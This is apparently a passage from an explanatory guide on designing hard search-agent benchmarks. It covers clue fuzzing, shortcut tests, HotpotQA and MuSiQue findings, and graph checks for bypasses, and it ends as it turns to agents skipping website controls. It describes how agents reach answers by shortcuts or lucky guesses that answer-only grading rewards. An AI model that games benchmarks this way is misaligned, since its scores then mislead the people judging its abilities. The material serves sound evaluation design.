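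Aji and colleagues use similar clues, called fingerprints, when more than one candidate fits a question. Their example is a book with exactly 13 illustrations of cats. Fingerprints are useful for repairing questions because replacing a revealing clue with a vaguer one often means that other candidates also fit. A fingerprint can rule these out without giving the solver a useful search term.

For the lighthouse question, the author might ask which of Renn's lighthouses lost its keeper in the same year that the nearest railway station closed. The history society's table still has the automation dates, but the solver now also needs the stations' closing dates. The author also has to check every other lighthouse by Renn for the same coincidence. Counts can also go out of date. If a question says that a cast has "exactly two" winners of an award, it becomes false when a third member wins, but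 "at least two" stays true.

Deng and colleagues tested how much derived facts contribute by removing them from their system and changing nothing else. They ran an agent on 3,000 questions from each version. Without derived facts, the agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 67.3%, and its successful attempts used an average of 78.6 searches and other retrieval calls instead of 92.3. The answer also appeared slightly earlier, after an average of 14.2 rounds instead of 16.1. Derived facts therefore seem to make questions moderately harder to search. The system's other controls, including the mixing of sources, were still in place, so derived facts might matter more in a benchmark without those controls. The test didn't measure how many direct answer pages the derived facts removed.

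### Why a pass expires

Passing the search check means that the queries tried, on the engines used that day, found no page that gave the answer. Since then, someone may have published a list, digitised a local newspaper or answered an old forum post. An engine may have changed its ranking or started to generate summaries.

Because answers go out of date, Pham and colleagues record the year in which each answer last changed and a date for its next review. They classify 31.1% of the questions as having answers that never change and 43.7% as having answers that change over several years. The rest have answers that typically change within a year. A page that gives the answer directly can appear later even if the answer never changes, so every question needs a date for repeating the search check. Questions about recent events may need the earliest dates. *LiveBrowseComp* relies on obscure facts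 from the previous 90 days, and a film or software flaw with two pages about it in March may have ten by the autumn.

Repeating the check takes much less time than writing new questions. Pham and colleagues spent over an hour on each question on average, including about 45 minutes on the first draft. With a good log, a program can rerun the old queries and flag any new result that contains the answer, so a person only has to read those. Rerunning the old queries also repeats any gaps in the original author's search, so it makes sense to add a few new queries each time, perhaps from agents' trajectories.

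A new page that directly answers a question doesn't affect scores from before it was published, but comparing those scores with later ones may make newer agents look better than they are.

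## Finding clues that identify the answer on their own

A single clue may identify the answer even if no page answers the question directly. The clue may fit too few candidates, or it may contain an exposed constant that a solver can paste into a search engine. A clue that fits too few candidates has to be changed to fit more, while an exposed constant only has to be made harder to search for.

### Selective clues and searchable clues

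A clue can identify the answer on its own even if it contains no rare words and no name to copy into a search. In Deng and colleagues' 1951 question, the agent found the year with the query "first regular full-color programming US television network final week June". The query worked because the description fits only one event, which happened in 1951.

The question about the union leader Jack Munro disguised his union and the city but left his remark exposed. It described the union as one whose initials could also stand for a water association or a wrestling organisation. The agent worked out the union and the city, copied the remark, and searched for "IWA union leader Kelowna 1980s 'want to work not protest'". The union and the city alone might have fitted several officials, so the remark was probably what identified Munro.

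*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025), which presents a system that generates training questions for search agents, includes a similar run. The question asked which computer a software developer first bought with his father, and it described the developer as living "in a hole in the map". The agent searched for that phrase and found an interview that named him. It then took several more steps to check that he had designed a solar-powered fridge and enjoyed caving, before it found the computer on his blog. Searching for the phrase was enough to identify the developer, which was the hard part, even though the later checks make the run look thorough.

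The two faults can occur separately or together:

| | Fits one or two candidates | Fits many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to search for | A DOI, an ISBN, an exact quotation | The name of a university |
| Hard to search for | A book with exactly 13 illustrations of cats | Someone who worked at a university in France |

A university's name doesn't identify a person by itself, but it lets a solver go straight to the university's staff lists. The number of cat illustrations doesn't offer a shortcut as long as nobody publishes it.

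### Explicit identifiers

An explicit identifier can give away the answer because it points to one item and is easy to look up. A DOI belongs to a single item, and an ISBN to one edition of one book. An exact quotation has the same problem, since a run of eight or ten words rarely occurs in two independent texts and most search engines can search for an exact phrase. A much-repeated quotation is usually worse, because most of the pages that repeat it also name the speaker. A full name with a date of birth also points to one person and is easy to search for, even if the name is common.

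These properties are a problem only when the identifier is in the question. If a question asks *for* the DOI of an article that the solver must find from vague clues, the solver has no identifier to paste. A program can grade the answer by exact comparison, and a solver can't guess it. A year is easier to guess, because a solver who knows only the decade has a one in ten chance of being right.

*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea more widely. Its system, which also writes training questions, asks for an attribute of the central entity instead of the entity itself, to make the question harder and the answer easier to verify. The extra step may be only a short lookup, as with the developer's computer, so it doesn't make up for a clue that identifies the entity on its own.

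### Searching for one clue at a time

To test for selectivity, an author searches for each clue alone and counts the plausible candidates. Deng and colleagues applied this measure to agents' successful runs. They had GPT-5.5 split each question into clues and match every clue to the searches that concerned it. A clue counted as too narrow if those searches left only one or two plausible answers. An author can use the same threshold on a draft:

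1. Split the question into clues with one condition each.
2. Search for each clue in two or three wordings, adding the kind of thing the question asks for, such as "film" or "year".
3. List every candidate in the results that a sensible solver might propose.
4. Flag the clue if the list has only one or two entries.
5. Search separately for each name, number and distinctive phrase, and flag any that leads to the answer or to an entity the solver was supposed to work out.

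Deng and colleagues give Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes in two different scientific fields as an example of an overly distinctive fact, since it fits only her. Without the word "scientific", the clue would also fit Linus Pauling, who won the prizes for chemistry and for peace. Two candidates are still too few, because a solver can check both against the rest of the question almost as quickly as one. Their example of a suitable fact is that Curie worked at a university in France.

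On the 1951 question, the test finds more shortcuts than the agent's run did. The convention on displaced persons is the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose usual name includes the year. The grappling match is probably Masahiko Kimura's defeat of Hélio Gracie in Brazil in October 1951. The remaining clue, about when a larger organisation joined the United Nations system, indicates the refugee agency's field of work but doesn't narrow down the year. So three of the four clues, including the television clue, each point to 1951. If the question writer had blurred only the television clue, the next agent could have started with the convention.

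The count depends on search rankings as well as on the facts. A clue that fits thousands of people can fail the test because one famous person fills the first page of results. That failure still matters because an agent will probably see the same page, but the remedy may be a less famous answer rather than a vaguer clue. A clue that fits only one candidate can also pass, if no query brings that candidate up. The test doesn't cover pairs of clues that identify the answer together.

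Running a search for every clue may be impractical for a system that generates thousands of questions. Deng and colleagues' system instead uses a language model to judge whether each fact narrows the possibilities too much. This takes fewer resources than searching, but the model has to estimate how many other entities share the fact.

### Five ways to blur a value

Fuzzing replaces an exact name or value with a description that is true but harder to search for. Deng and colleagues' system chooses among five strategies based on the value's type, distinctiveness and role in the question. The last column of this table gives the number of values that fit each replacement.

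| Strategy | Exact value | Replacement | Values that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Harvard University | An Ivy League university | 8 |
| Range | 1863 | The second half of the nineteenth century | 50 |
| Description of form | 9 September | A date whose month and day are the same number | 12 |
| Arithmetic | 42 years old | An age that is a multiple of six | 14, for ages from 18 to 100 |
| Exclusion | Wednesday | A weekday that is not Monday | 4, from Tuesday to Friday |

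Categories and ranges address both faults because they fit more candidates and remove the original string. Arithmetic and descriptions of form can hide the string while keeping the clue fairly selective. For example, Deng and colleagues describe 17,921 as a five-digit prime number whose digits add up to 20. Several hundred numbers fit, so the clue still rules out around 99% of five-digit numbers. An agent that can run code could list them all, but the list wouldn't help it decide where to search.

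How much an exclusion narrows the answer depends on how the solver reads the clue. Their replacement for "Canada" is "a North American country that doesn't border Mexico". If North America includes Central America and the Caribbean, 19 countries fit. A solver who thinks of North America as Canada, the United States and Mexico will immediately answer Canada.

A description that replaces a name can also be specific enough to identify what it hides. Few cities take their name from an Indigenous word for "grizzly bear", and the agent easily found Kelowna. An author should therefore repeat the one-clue test after fuzzing, both for the answer and for the hidden names.

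One of Deng and colleagues' repairs combines several small changes. The question asks who directed a film, and three of its clues were too revealing:

| Clue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Running time in minutes | Three digits that add up to 10 | Three digits that add up to a multiple of 5 |
| Aviation incident in the release year | The Soviet Union shot down the target | Some country shot it down during the Cold War |
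| Where the incident originated | An institution with four runways | An international airport |

The repair did not change the other clues, which are that the plot involves business schemes and a growing scam, and that the composer plays a keyboard instrument.

According to Deng and colleagues, the clues about the Soviet Union and the number of runways together identified the incident, which revealed the film's release year. The incident was probably the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had left Kennedy Airport in New York in 1983. A solver who knew the year had to consider only films from that year with a suitable running time.

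Most of the improvement probably comes from hiding the year. Five running times between 100 and 150 minutes have digits that add up to 10, and ten have digits that add up to a multiple of 5, so the new running-time clue only doubles the number of candidates. If countries shot down aircraft in 15 different years of the Cold War, hiding the incident multiplies the number of candidates by about 15.

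When Deng and colleagues removed only fuzzing from their system, an agent's accuracy rose by almost 15 percentage points, much more than when they removed derived facts.

### What other systems blur

Li and colleagues mostly blur exact values. They turn dates into vague periods, amounts into statements such as "a market share of less than 1%", and names into hints, such as an institution whose founder has the initial F. Such rules could easily miss "a hole in the map", which is not a name, date or amount.

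One step in Zhang and colleagues' procedure might catch it. The system first replaces names with generic descriptions (Albert Einstein becomes "a famous physicist"), then replaces numbers and dates with ranges or approximations. Finally, a language model rewords each fact without changing its meaning. If a model had reworded Munro's remark to say that people preferred jobs to demonstrations, the agent would have had no exact phrase to paste.

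The same system then tries to select the set of blurred facts that fits the fewest entities, on the condition that a strong agent, such as OpenAI's o3 with search tools, can't find the intended entity from superficial cues. Any question writer wants the same two things, a unique answer and no easy searches. Having few matches provides the first, and the condition provides the second.

*WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) deletes some revealing clues and blurs others. One of its questions asks in which minute a player scored the winning goal in a final of the FA Cup, English football's main knockout competition. The original version names Manchester United as the losers and gives the scorer's age at death. The rewritten version calls the losing team a "First Division giant" and omits the age.

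Across the dataset, five rounds of this rewriting lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 86.6% to 67.1% and raised its average number of rounds of tool use from 7.9 to 9.9. These figures don't separate the effect of deleting clues from that of blurring them, and accuracy may have fallen partly because some questions became ambiguous.

The rewritten football question still comes close to failing the one-clue test, because it includes the clue that a Second Division club beat the giant. Once a solver guesses that the match was an FA Cup final, only three finals since the Second World War fit (1973, 1976 and 1980). The solver can then look up the three winning goals without identifying the World Cup referee the question begins with.

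Another system, ASearcher, combines fuzzing with injection, which *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) describes as replacing a name with facts about its bearer. Injection removes an exposed constant, but each fact it adds may be selective. Zhang and colleagues had o3 answer 800 of ASearcher's questions, and it made at most one tool call on at least half of them. Injection may not be the cause, since some of these questions may have been easy from the start or familiar to the model, but it didn't guarantee a long search.

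### How vague a question can become

Each time an author makes a clue fit more candidates, it becomes more likely that some wrong candidate fits the whole question. Suppose there are *N* candidates and *k* independent clues, and that the clues fit shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the candidates. Then

expected wrong matches = (*N* − 1) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

With 100,000 candidates and clues that each fit 10% of them, five clues leave about one wrong match on average, and a sixth reduces this to 0.1. The chance that at least one wrong candidate fits every clue is about 63% with five clues and 10% with six. In a benchmark of 500 questions, about 48 would have a second valid answer if each question had six such clues, and about five would if each had seven.

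Blurring one clue can undo much of this. If a question writer blurs one of six clues so that it fits 50% of the candidates instead of 10%, the expected number of wrong matches rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chance of at least one rises to 39%.

| Share of candidates each clue fits | Candidates left by one clue | Clues needed for 0.1 expected wrong matches or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2 |
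| 1% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 6 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 9 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 20 |

A clue can be fairly specific and still pass the one-clue test. One that fits 1% of the candidates leaves 1,000, and three such clues are enough to make the answer nearly unique. But any two of them leave only about ten candidates, so clues that each fit between 1% and 10% are probably the best compromise. Clues that fit half the candidates are hardly worth including, since a question would need twenty of them.

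The calculation is wrong if the clues are correlated. Suppose the candidates are people, and the clues are that someone studied law, worked as a barrister, wrote legal textbooks, sat as a judge and advised a government on legislation. Each clue might fit 10% of the pool, but someone who fits one is much more likely to fit the others. If every clue after the first fits half of the remaining candidates instead of a tenth, the five clues leave about 625 wrong matches instead of one.

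The number of candidates that fit two clues can also be smaller than the calculation assumes. Many people have won Olympic medals and many have been bishops, but very few have done both, so that pair could identify the answer by itself. An author can list 50 candidates that fit one clue and count how many fit the next, instead of multiplying overall shares.

*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts actual matches, so it doesn't have to assume independence. It builds its 544 questions from a graph of about 7.6 million Wikipedia pages and the links between them. If page A links to page B, the link's search space is all pages of A's type that link to B. For an album that links to a producer, the search space is every album whose page links to that producer.

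In each of the 282 questions with a tree structure, three links lead from the answer to other entities. The system uses a link only if at least four candidates fit it. It checks that only the answer fits all three links, and that dropping any one of them lets in another candidate. It also checks that neither a search engine nor a language model can identify an entity directly from the description of a link.

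A solver who knew the producer could check all four candidate albums in minutes. Most of the protection comes from also hiding the producer's name, so that the solver has to work it out from other clues. The counts are approximate, because a link shows only that one page mentions another. Five albums might link to a producer who worked on just one of them, and the words "produced by" would then identify that album on their own, even though the link count is five.

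The graph can't guarantee that an answer is unique on the open web either. Human annotators could not rule out other answers for 29.2% of the questions, or about 159, although a thorough search found none. If one of those questions does have a second valid answer, an agent that gives it will be marked wrong.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their fuzzed questions, and discard those that o3 fails in every attempt. This removes many questions that have no findable answer, but not all ambiguous ones, since o3 may give the gold answer to a question that has two valid answers. In a benchmark, the rule would also discard sound questions that were too hard for o3.

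A question writer can often narrow a vague question without restoring the names. One draft by Deng and colleagues described a politician using "a certain European capital", "a certain year" and "a region", but an unrelated person also fitted the description. They replaced these phrases with the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe, the mid-twentieth century and a federated state. The first change alone reduces the possible cities from more than forty to two or three.

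### Questions nobody would ask

Fuzzed questions can read like riddles. One of Zhao and colleagues' questions asks for an album and calls the hidden entities Album A and Persons B to E. It describes social work, the discipline Person C studied, as having roughly three classic methods, namely casework, group work and community intervention. Nobody who wanted to identify an album would ask like this. Such questions weaken a benchmark's construct validity when people read the score as evidence about ordinary research, even if the questions have no shortcuts.

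In *MONACO*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues studied how natural benchmark questions seem to readers. They showed 18 graduate students 900 questions, 100 from each of nine benchmarks, without saying where the questions came from. The students judged whether each question was most likely written by an expert, an ordinary user or a rule-based program, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely the asker was to know the answer already.

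Questions from the four partly machine-generated benchmarks generally scored higher on both measures of artificiality than questions from the natural ones. The students thought a program had written 20% of the questions in MONACO, the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 7% in Natural Questions, an older benchmark of simpler questions. Each student rated 50 questions, only one student judged each question, and all the students worked in language processing or data management. The contrast between the two groups of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than any single figure. BrowseComp wasn't in the study, but Wolfson and colleagues compare its questions to trivia, because the writer already knows the answer and wants to challenge someone else.

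Their own questions are hard because they require collecting and comparing many facts, so there is no name to hide. One asks whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing parties to have women as leaders, and the evidence is spread over 719 Wikipedia pages. But such questions test a different skill from finding one obscure item, and a single published table of party leaders could make this one easy.

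Liu and colleagues criticise methods that repeatedly add facts for producing unnatural questions, and present deletion as the remedy. Deletion does keep questions shorter, but their wording can still be unnatural. Few people would call Portsmouth a "centuries-old Royal Naval stronghold", for example. Liu and colleagues concede that very hard queries are rare in ordinary use, but argue that agents need to train on them to become better at searching than people.

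A similar defence applies to benchmarks, because a test may use unrealistic tasks to isolate one skill. An optician's chart, for example, shows unrelated letters so that patients can't guess them from context. But the comparison holds only if the skill carries over to real use. For fuzzed questions, that would mean showing that agents with higher scores also do better on hard questions people really ask. Without that evidence, the score supports a claim about finding things from vague descriptions, not about research in general.

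Fuzzing a value with a category or range is also much less artificial than fuzzing it with arithmetic or a description of its form. People who half remember a film might say that it came out in the eighties and had some British actor in it, but they wouldn't remember its running time as three digits that add up to a multiple of 5. It makes sense to try categories and ranges first, and to save the other two methods for values that are still too easy to search for.

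## Testing whether every step of a question is needed

A question can pass the one-clue test and still let a solver skip most of the intended steps, because two ordinary clues together may be enough to find the answer. Multi-step questions are especially vulnerable because their difficulty is supposed to come from having to find things in a certain order.

### How a chain collapses

In a multi-step question, each search supplies a name that the next search needs. In the question about the Slovenian novelist, for example, the dedication supplies the name of the piano teacher, whose festival later moved into a disused sawmill. A solver can skip the dedication and the teacher, however, because the words "Slovenian" and "sawmill" are enough to find the festival. The question never says that the festival is in Slovenia, but a Slovenian novelist probably had a piano teacher in Slovenia, who probably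 founded a festival there, so a solver can guess the country. Countries, periods and professions often carry over from one step to the next, so it is worth searching for the first and last clues together even when the first describes somebody else.

Some chains pass this test. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* describes a question that starts from a quoted passage in a monograph on Spanish visual culture. The solver must identify the monograph's dedicatee, and then the film that person analysed in chapter 4 of a 2002 book in Spanish. The quotation is enough to identify the monograph, but searching for the first and last clues together would help little, because many books in Spanish from 2002 might discuss a film in their fourth chapter. All the models identified the monograph and the dedicatee but failed at the last step.

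### What HotpotQA taught

Researchers found shortcuts in reading tests years before anyone built benchmarks for search agents. Much of this work used HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote each question to require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, a model receives those two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which are other paragraphs that share words with the question.

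Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately and gave the answer from the most promising one. It could not combine two paragraphs, yet it scored 67.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with the gold answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The best system at the time scored about 70.

For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The solver is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the solver can ignore the reserve.

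People could also answer without every step. On 200 questions of this kind, they scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two needed paragraphs. The model still scored 52.1 when it saw only five words of the question, starting from "what" or "which".

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, ran a similar test on single sentences. Their models scored each sentence separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. The better model succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The solver is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group and then find that its head office is in Delhi, but the sentence that mentions Delhi repeats so much of the question that a model can find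 it by matching words. The test somewhat overstates the problem, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers. Even so, Chen and Durrett advise running a test like this while building a multi-step dataset.

These experiments showed what a deliberately limited model could do, but not whether ordinary models took the same shortcuts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a way to measure this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. They split the facts needed for an answer into two groups and ran the model twice, leaving out a different group each time. They then took whichever answer the model was more confident in. If that answer was right, the model could answer without connecting the two groups, which they call disconnected reasoning.

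XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points depended on connecting facts. A much simpler model had scored roughly as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning.

Trivedi and colleagues also made the dataset harder to exploit by adding copies of each question with a needed paragraph missing. A model got credit only if it recognised that those copies lacked enough information. The score of a model trained to use disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

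### Filtering out weak links

The next step was to build dependence into the questions from the start. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, made multi-step questions by joining simple ones from existing datasets. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. Before accepting a pair, they hid that name in the later question and gave it to a strong model. If the model still found the answer, they discarded the pair. For a model *M*, the condition on every link from a step *j* to a later step *i* is

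*M*(step *i* with the answer to step *j* hidden) ≠ the answer to step *i*

This filter would have removed a HotpotQA question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a solver can find the novel without identifying him. If the question asked only for the novel the author was best known for, three novels in the paragraphs would fit, and the solver would have to identify the author.

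Long chains need this protection most. Suppose a model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can guess the last answer without the earlier steps with probability *r*. Following a chain of *k* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*k*, while skipping to the end succeeds with probability *r* regardless of the chain's length. If *p* is 90%, following a three-step chain succeeds 73% of the time and a four-step chain 66%. If *r* is 70%, adding the fourth step makes skipping the better strategy.

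The resulting dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four steps. A model limited to single steps scored about 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets, and the gap between people and models was three times as wide.

### From ten paragraphs to the open web

Some of the HotpotQA shortcuts existed only because the model had just ten paragraphs to choose from. Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions by what made them solvable in one step, and most of their categories have a clear counterpart on the web.

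| Kind of question | Number | Steps needed with ten paragraphs | Steps probably needed on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps are necessary | 27 | Two | Two, unless a page combines them |
| The distractors are too weak | 35 | One | Usually two |
| Part of the question is redundant | 26 | One | One |
| The question never had two steps | 8 | One | One |
| The question or answer is faulty | 4 | – | – |

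A question in the second row asks which government position a certain actress held. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held one, but Wikipedia has many. Searching the web instead of the ten paragraphs therefore fixes some of these questions, because there are more candidates, but not the 34 questions that are redundant or have only one step. Someone may also have published a web page that already joins the two facts, a risk that the fixed paragraphs mostly lacked.

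The one-paragraph model did much worse when it had to search all of Wikipedia, scoring 38.4 instead of 67.1. This drop doesn't show that the larger collection closed most of the shortcuts, because the search method often missed the needed paragraphs. It matched words, and a question about a nature reserve doesn't contain the word "bonobo". Current agents search far better. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.1, and when Min and colleagues added the two needed paragraphs to those 500, it scored 53.1.

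Some of these tests carry over to the web better than others. A benchmark builder cannot remove a fact from the web the way they could remove a paragraph from a list of ten, but they can remove clues from the question. This tests something slightly different, because the question becomes less specific while all the evidence remains available.

The method of hiding a name can be used here almost unchanged. For the festival question, the question writer would give an agent only the last step, with the festival's name replaced by "a music festival". If the agent still finds the year the festival moved to the sawmill, the earlier steps are unnecessary. The test takes one run for each link between steps.

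The result also depends on the solver. When Min and colleagues chose new distractors to mislead their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on distractors of this kind, its score rose to 60.1. Likewise, if one web agent can't shortcut a question, another agent that works differently may still be able to.

### Looking for bypasses in a graph

A system that writes questions automatically can look for bypasses in the structure of a draft before it runs any searches. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, do this for a benchmark of 800 questions about recent facts. In each round of writing, a language model converts the draft into a graph. The nodes are sets of things or values, such as festivals or years, and each edge is one of three operations:

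- a projection follows a relation, for instance from a teacher to the festivals that the teacher founded;
- an intersection keeps only what two sets have in common;
- a complement keeps everything outside a set.

A standard graph program then checks for parts of the graph that are disconnected from the rest and for paths to the answer that skip intermediate nodes. A disconnected part makes the question look longer but isn't needed to reach the answer. The system reports both faults to the model that writes the questions so it can try to avoid them in the next round. Writing continues until neither fault remains, the draft has been through at least five rounds, and the graph has at least five edges.

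Human authors could also use two rules from the models' instructions. The model that draws the graph must follow the question's literal wording, and may not use the intended reasoning to connect parts that the wording leaves separate. Otherwise the graph would show the author's plan rather than the question. The model that writes the question must tie the question's final clause to the last unidentified thing in the chain, not to a public event or a well-known attribute. The festival question breaks this rule, because a solver can look up a festival's move to a sawmill without knowing who founded it.

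A graph can't show whether a bypass works. When two branches meet at the answer, either one is a shortcut only if it leaves few enough candidates by itself, and the graph doesn't record how many candidates each branch leaves or which pages exist. The questions are hard. The highest score on the English ones was 46.2%, by Claude Opus 4.8. But recent facts and vague wording also make them hard, so the score doesn't show how much difficulty the graph check adds.

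*WebShaper* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule for training questions. It calls a value given in the question a constant, and anything the solver has to find a variable. A link between two constants is redundant, such as the statement that the football club Dynamo Berlin is based in Berlin. A constant linked directly to the answer is a potential shortcut, because a solver may guess the answer from it and ignore the rest of the chain.

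Their system avoids both by expanding the question only at its outer ends. It replaces a constant there with a variable and adds a small question whose answer is that constant. The final answer stays the same, but the known values are one step further from it. In the festival question, "a disused sawmill" might become a building that the solver has to identify from the history of the company that owned it.

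For all three base models that Tao and colleagues tried, agents trained on these questions did better than agents trained on questions extended in a single line. This is evidence that the questions are useful for training, but it doesn't show how many bypasses remain.

One of their examples can probably be solved without one of its steps. The answer is the title of a section by an author who also wrote an article on contact between the medieval Norse and Native North Americans. A further clue identifies the journal through another article, about artefacts from Lake Mohave. But the description of the first article is very close to the title of a paper by the archaeologist Robert McGhee, so one search should find him without the journal. The Lake Mohave clue therefore adds a branch to the graph but probably doesn't add any work for the solver.

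### Fifteen runs for five clues

Testing the question itself requires searching with parts of it. Suppose the festival question has grown into a draft with five clues:

1. A novelist is Slovenian.
2. She trained as a vet.
3. She dedicated her first book to her piano teacher.
4. The teacher founded a summer music festival.
5. The festival takes place in a disused sawmill.

The draft now asks what year the festival was first held. Its five clues form 31 non-empty subsets, and the one-clue test has already covered the five single clues. A reasonable next step is to run an agent once on each of 15 more: the ten pairs, which can reveal bypasses, and the five sets that leave out one clue, which help show what each clue contributes.

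For each run, the author rewrites the shortened question so that it makes sense, keeping the final clause because it may itself contain a clue. The author then records the answer, the number of searches, and whether the agent ever found the novelist and the teacher. The author also needs a run on the full question for comparison, which most authors will want anyway.

The number of runs grows much more slowly than the number of subsets:

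| Clues | Non-empty subsets | Pairs | Sets with one clue left out | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 31 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 63 | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| 8 | 255 | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 45 | 10 | 55 |

The number of tool calls also depends on how long each run is. On the English questions in EvoBrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 14.4 searches and 8.8 page visits, so fifteen runs of that length would take about 350 calls per question. The pair runs can be much shorter because they only look for short routes. If the author stops each pair run after five calls, the total falls to about 166 per question, or 83,000 for a benchmark of 500 questions. Wang and colleagues used about 121,000 calls to construct their 800 questions, or roughly 150 per question, so the test would about double the tool use of an automated system like theirs.

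A person testing by hand can save effort by trying the first and last clues together, then any pair that includes an unusual place or object, and stopping to repair the question as soon as a pair bypasses the intended steps. In this draft, trying clues 1 and 5 would expose the bypass immediately.

The 15 runs don't test combinations of three clues. If two clues are enough to find the answer, any triple containing them is too, so the missing runs matter only where a shortcut needs three clues together. An author who can do a few more runs should choose triples that omit a whole step. For example, clues 1, 4 and 5 leave out everything that distinguishes this novelist from other Slovenians.

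### Reading the results

A pair of clues that leads to the answer is a bypass only if the agent skips the novelist, the teacher or both on the way to the festival. If it uses clues 3 and 4 to find the novelist, the teacher and then the festival, it has followed the intended route with fewer clues.

Leaving out one clue is harder to interpret, because the same answer can mean two different things. Suppose the author drops the clue about the novelist's training as a vet, and the agent still gives the right year. The clue may be a harmless check, useful for confirming that the agent has found the right novelist. Or the whole search for the novelist may be unnecessary. The record of the run usually settles it:

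| Result without the clue | What else the run shows | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | The agent still found the novelist and the teacher | The clue is a check, or it only narrows the search |
| Same answer | The agent never found them | A whole step is unnecessary |
| Different answer | The new answer fits all the remaining clues | The question needs the clue to have a single answer |
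| No answer | The agent ran out of leads | The clue may be needed, or the run may have been unlucky |

In this draft, the agent can drop clue 2, 3 or 4 and still find the festival through the sawmill, so the fault is in the chain, and deleting the vet clue wouldn't fix it. Suppose the author instead replaces the sawmill with the fact that the festival has changed venue once. Without the vet clue, the agent then has more novelists to check, but it still has to find the right one and her teacher. The vet clue is now a harmless check, although its wording hasn't changed. After such a repair, only the four pairs and four larger sets that contain the new clue need another run.

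A clue can also be unnecessary for identifying the answer but essential for reaching it. In the archive version of the ship question, the clue about the yard and the merchant isn't needed to identify the ship, but without it a solver has nothing to search for. Deleting it as redundant would make the question impossible to answer.

When one clue is omitted, a different answer is often the most informative result. A wrong candidate that fits four of the five clues also fits every smaller group drawn from those four. So if the author can name a wrong candidate for each omitted clue, at most five in all, no smaller group of clues identifies the answer. No number of failed runs can establish this. A question doesn't have to meet this standard, and one that does has no spare clue to identify the answer if a source turns out to be wrong.

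Spare clues add possible shortcuts. A sixth clue forms five new pairs with the existing clues, and any of those pairs might let an agent skip the intended search. Deng and colleagues have their system remove redundant facts before it writes the question. A human author might keep one spare clue that helps confirm the answer and delete the others.

### One route or a minimum effort

The condition in *MuSiQue* requires the solver to take every step of one particular route. That is reasonable for a small, fixed set of paragraphs, where the question writer knows all the evidence. On the web, it would count some legitimate research as a shortcut. For example, an agent might identify the piano teacher from a newspaper interview with the novelist, without seeing the dedication. If this took as much searching as the intended route, the question would still have tested the agent's ability to search.

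The test for disconnected reasoning has a similar problem. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that it unfairly penalises a model that connects the facts correctly but already knows one of them.

For most search benchmarks, it makes more sense to set a lower bound on the effort every route to the answer requires. Authors can then ignore which pages an agent visits and look only for routes that take much less effort than they intended.

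If a benchmark is supposed to measure multi-step reasoning, its questions should require more than effort. A solver might need 20 searches to check 20 candidates without ever using one result to write the next query. Every route to the answer that takes reasonably little effort should include some minimum number of consecutive steps, each depending on the result of the one before, whichever people or places the route passes through.

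An answer that appears late doesn't guarantee a chain of dependent searches. Deng and colleagues measured the most demanding chain that agents completed before the answer appeared. Its correlation with how late the answer appeared was only 0.31 on existing datasets and 0.36 on their own. Checking for a chain therefore requires reading the agent's queries, but most benchmarks grade only the answer. Wang and colleagues list answer-only grading as a limitation of EvoBrowseComp because a lucky guess earns the same credit as sound reasoning.

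Even a shortcut that is less reliable than the full chain can raise an agent's score. If an agent completes each of four steps 90% of the time, it succeeds on the full chain 66% of the time. Suppose a shortcut works 30% of the time. An agent that can tell when the shortcut has failed can try it first and follow the chain only if needed. If the two attempts are independent, this raises its success rate by ten points, to about 76%.

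## Checking tasks that are carried out on websites

A bypass lets the solver of a search question skip searches, and it lets an agent working on a website skip the site's own controls, such as the search form, filters, date pickers and menus. The agent may then return the right result without showing that it can use the site.

### Three ways around the controls

*Skim* (Wong, Nath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that speeds up web agents, uses the example of finding the cheapest blue headphones under $100 on Amazon. A person would type "blue headphones" into Amazon's search box, set a price limit, sort by price and read the first suitable result.

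An agent could instead enter the whole request into an outside search engine. The results may include a list of cheap headphones with prices and links, and the agent can answer from that list without using Amazon's filters.

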